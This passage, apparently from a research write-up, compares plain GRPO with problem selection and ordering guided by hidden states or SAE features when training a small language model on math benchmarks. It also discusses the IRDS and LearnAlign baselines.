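| Information used | Selecting problems | Ordering problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Hidden states | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| SAE features | 52.4 | 52.5 |

SAE features brought more than twice the gain of hidden states for both ordering and selection. For ordering, half of the difference comes from two extra AIME problems. The selection result is less likely to be luck, because the two versions scored the same on AIME and the SAE version did better on all five other benchmarks, but the difference is only 1.6 points on one small model.

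Jing and colleagues also tested IRDS, which selects problems for their coverage of groups of SAE features. It did only slightly better than LearnAlign, which selects problems by their gradients without an SAE. IRDS averaged 50.1% and took 500 steps to reach the targets, while LearnAlign averaged 49.9% and took 517. Both used the same training data and reinforcement learning algorithm as SAERL, so much of SAERL's advantage must come from how it uses SAE features.
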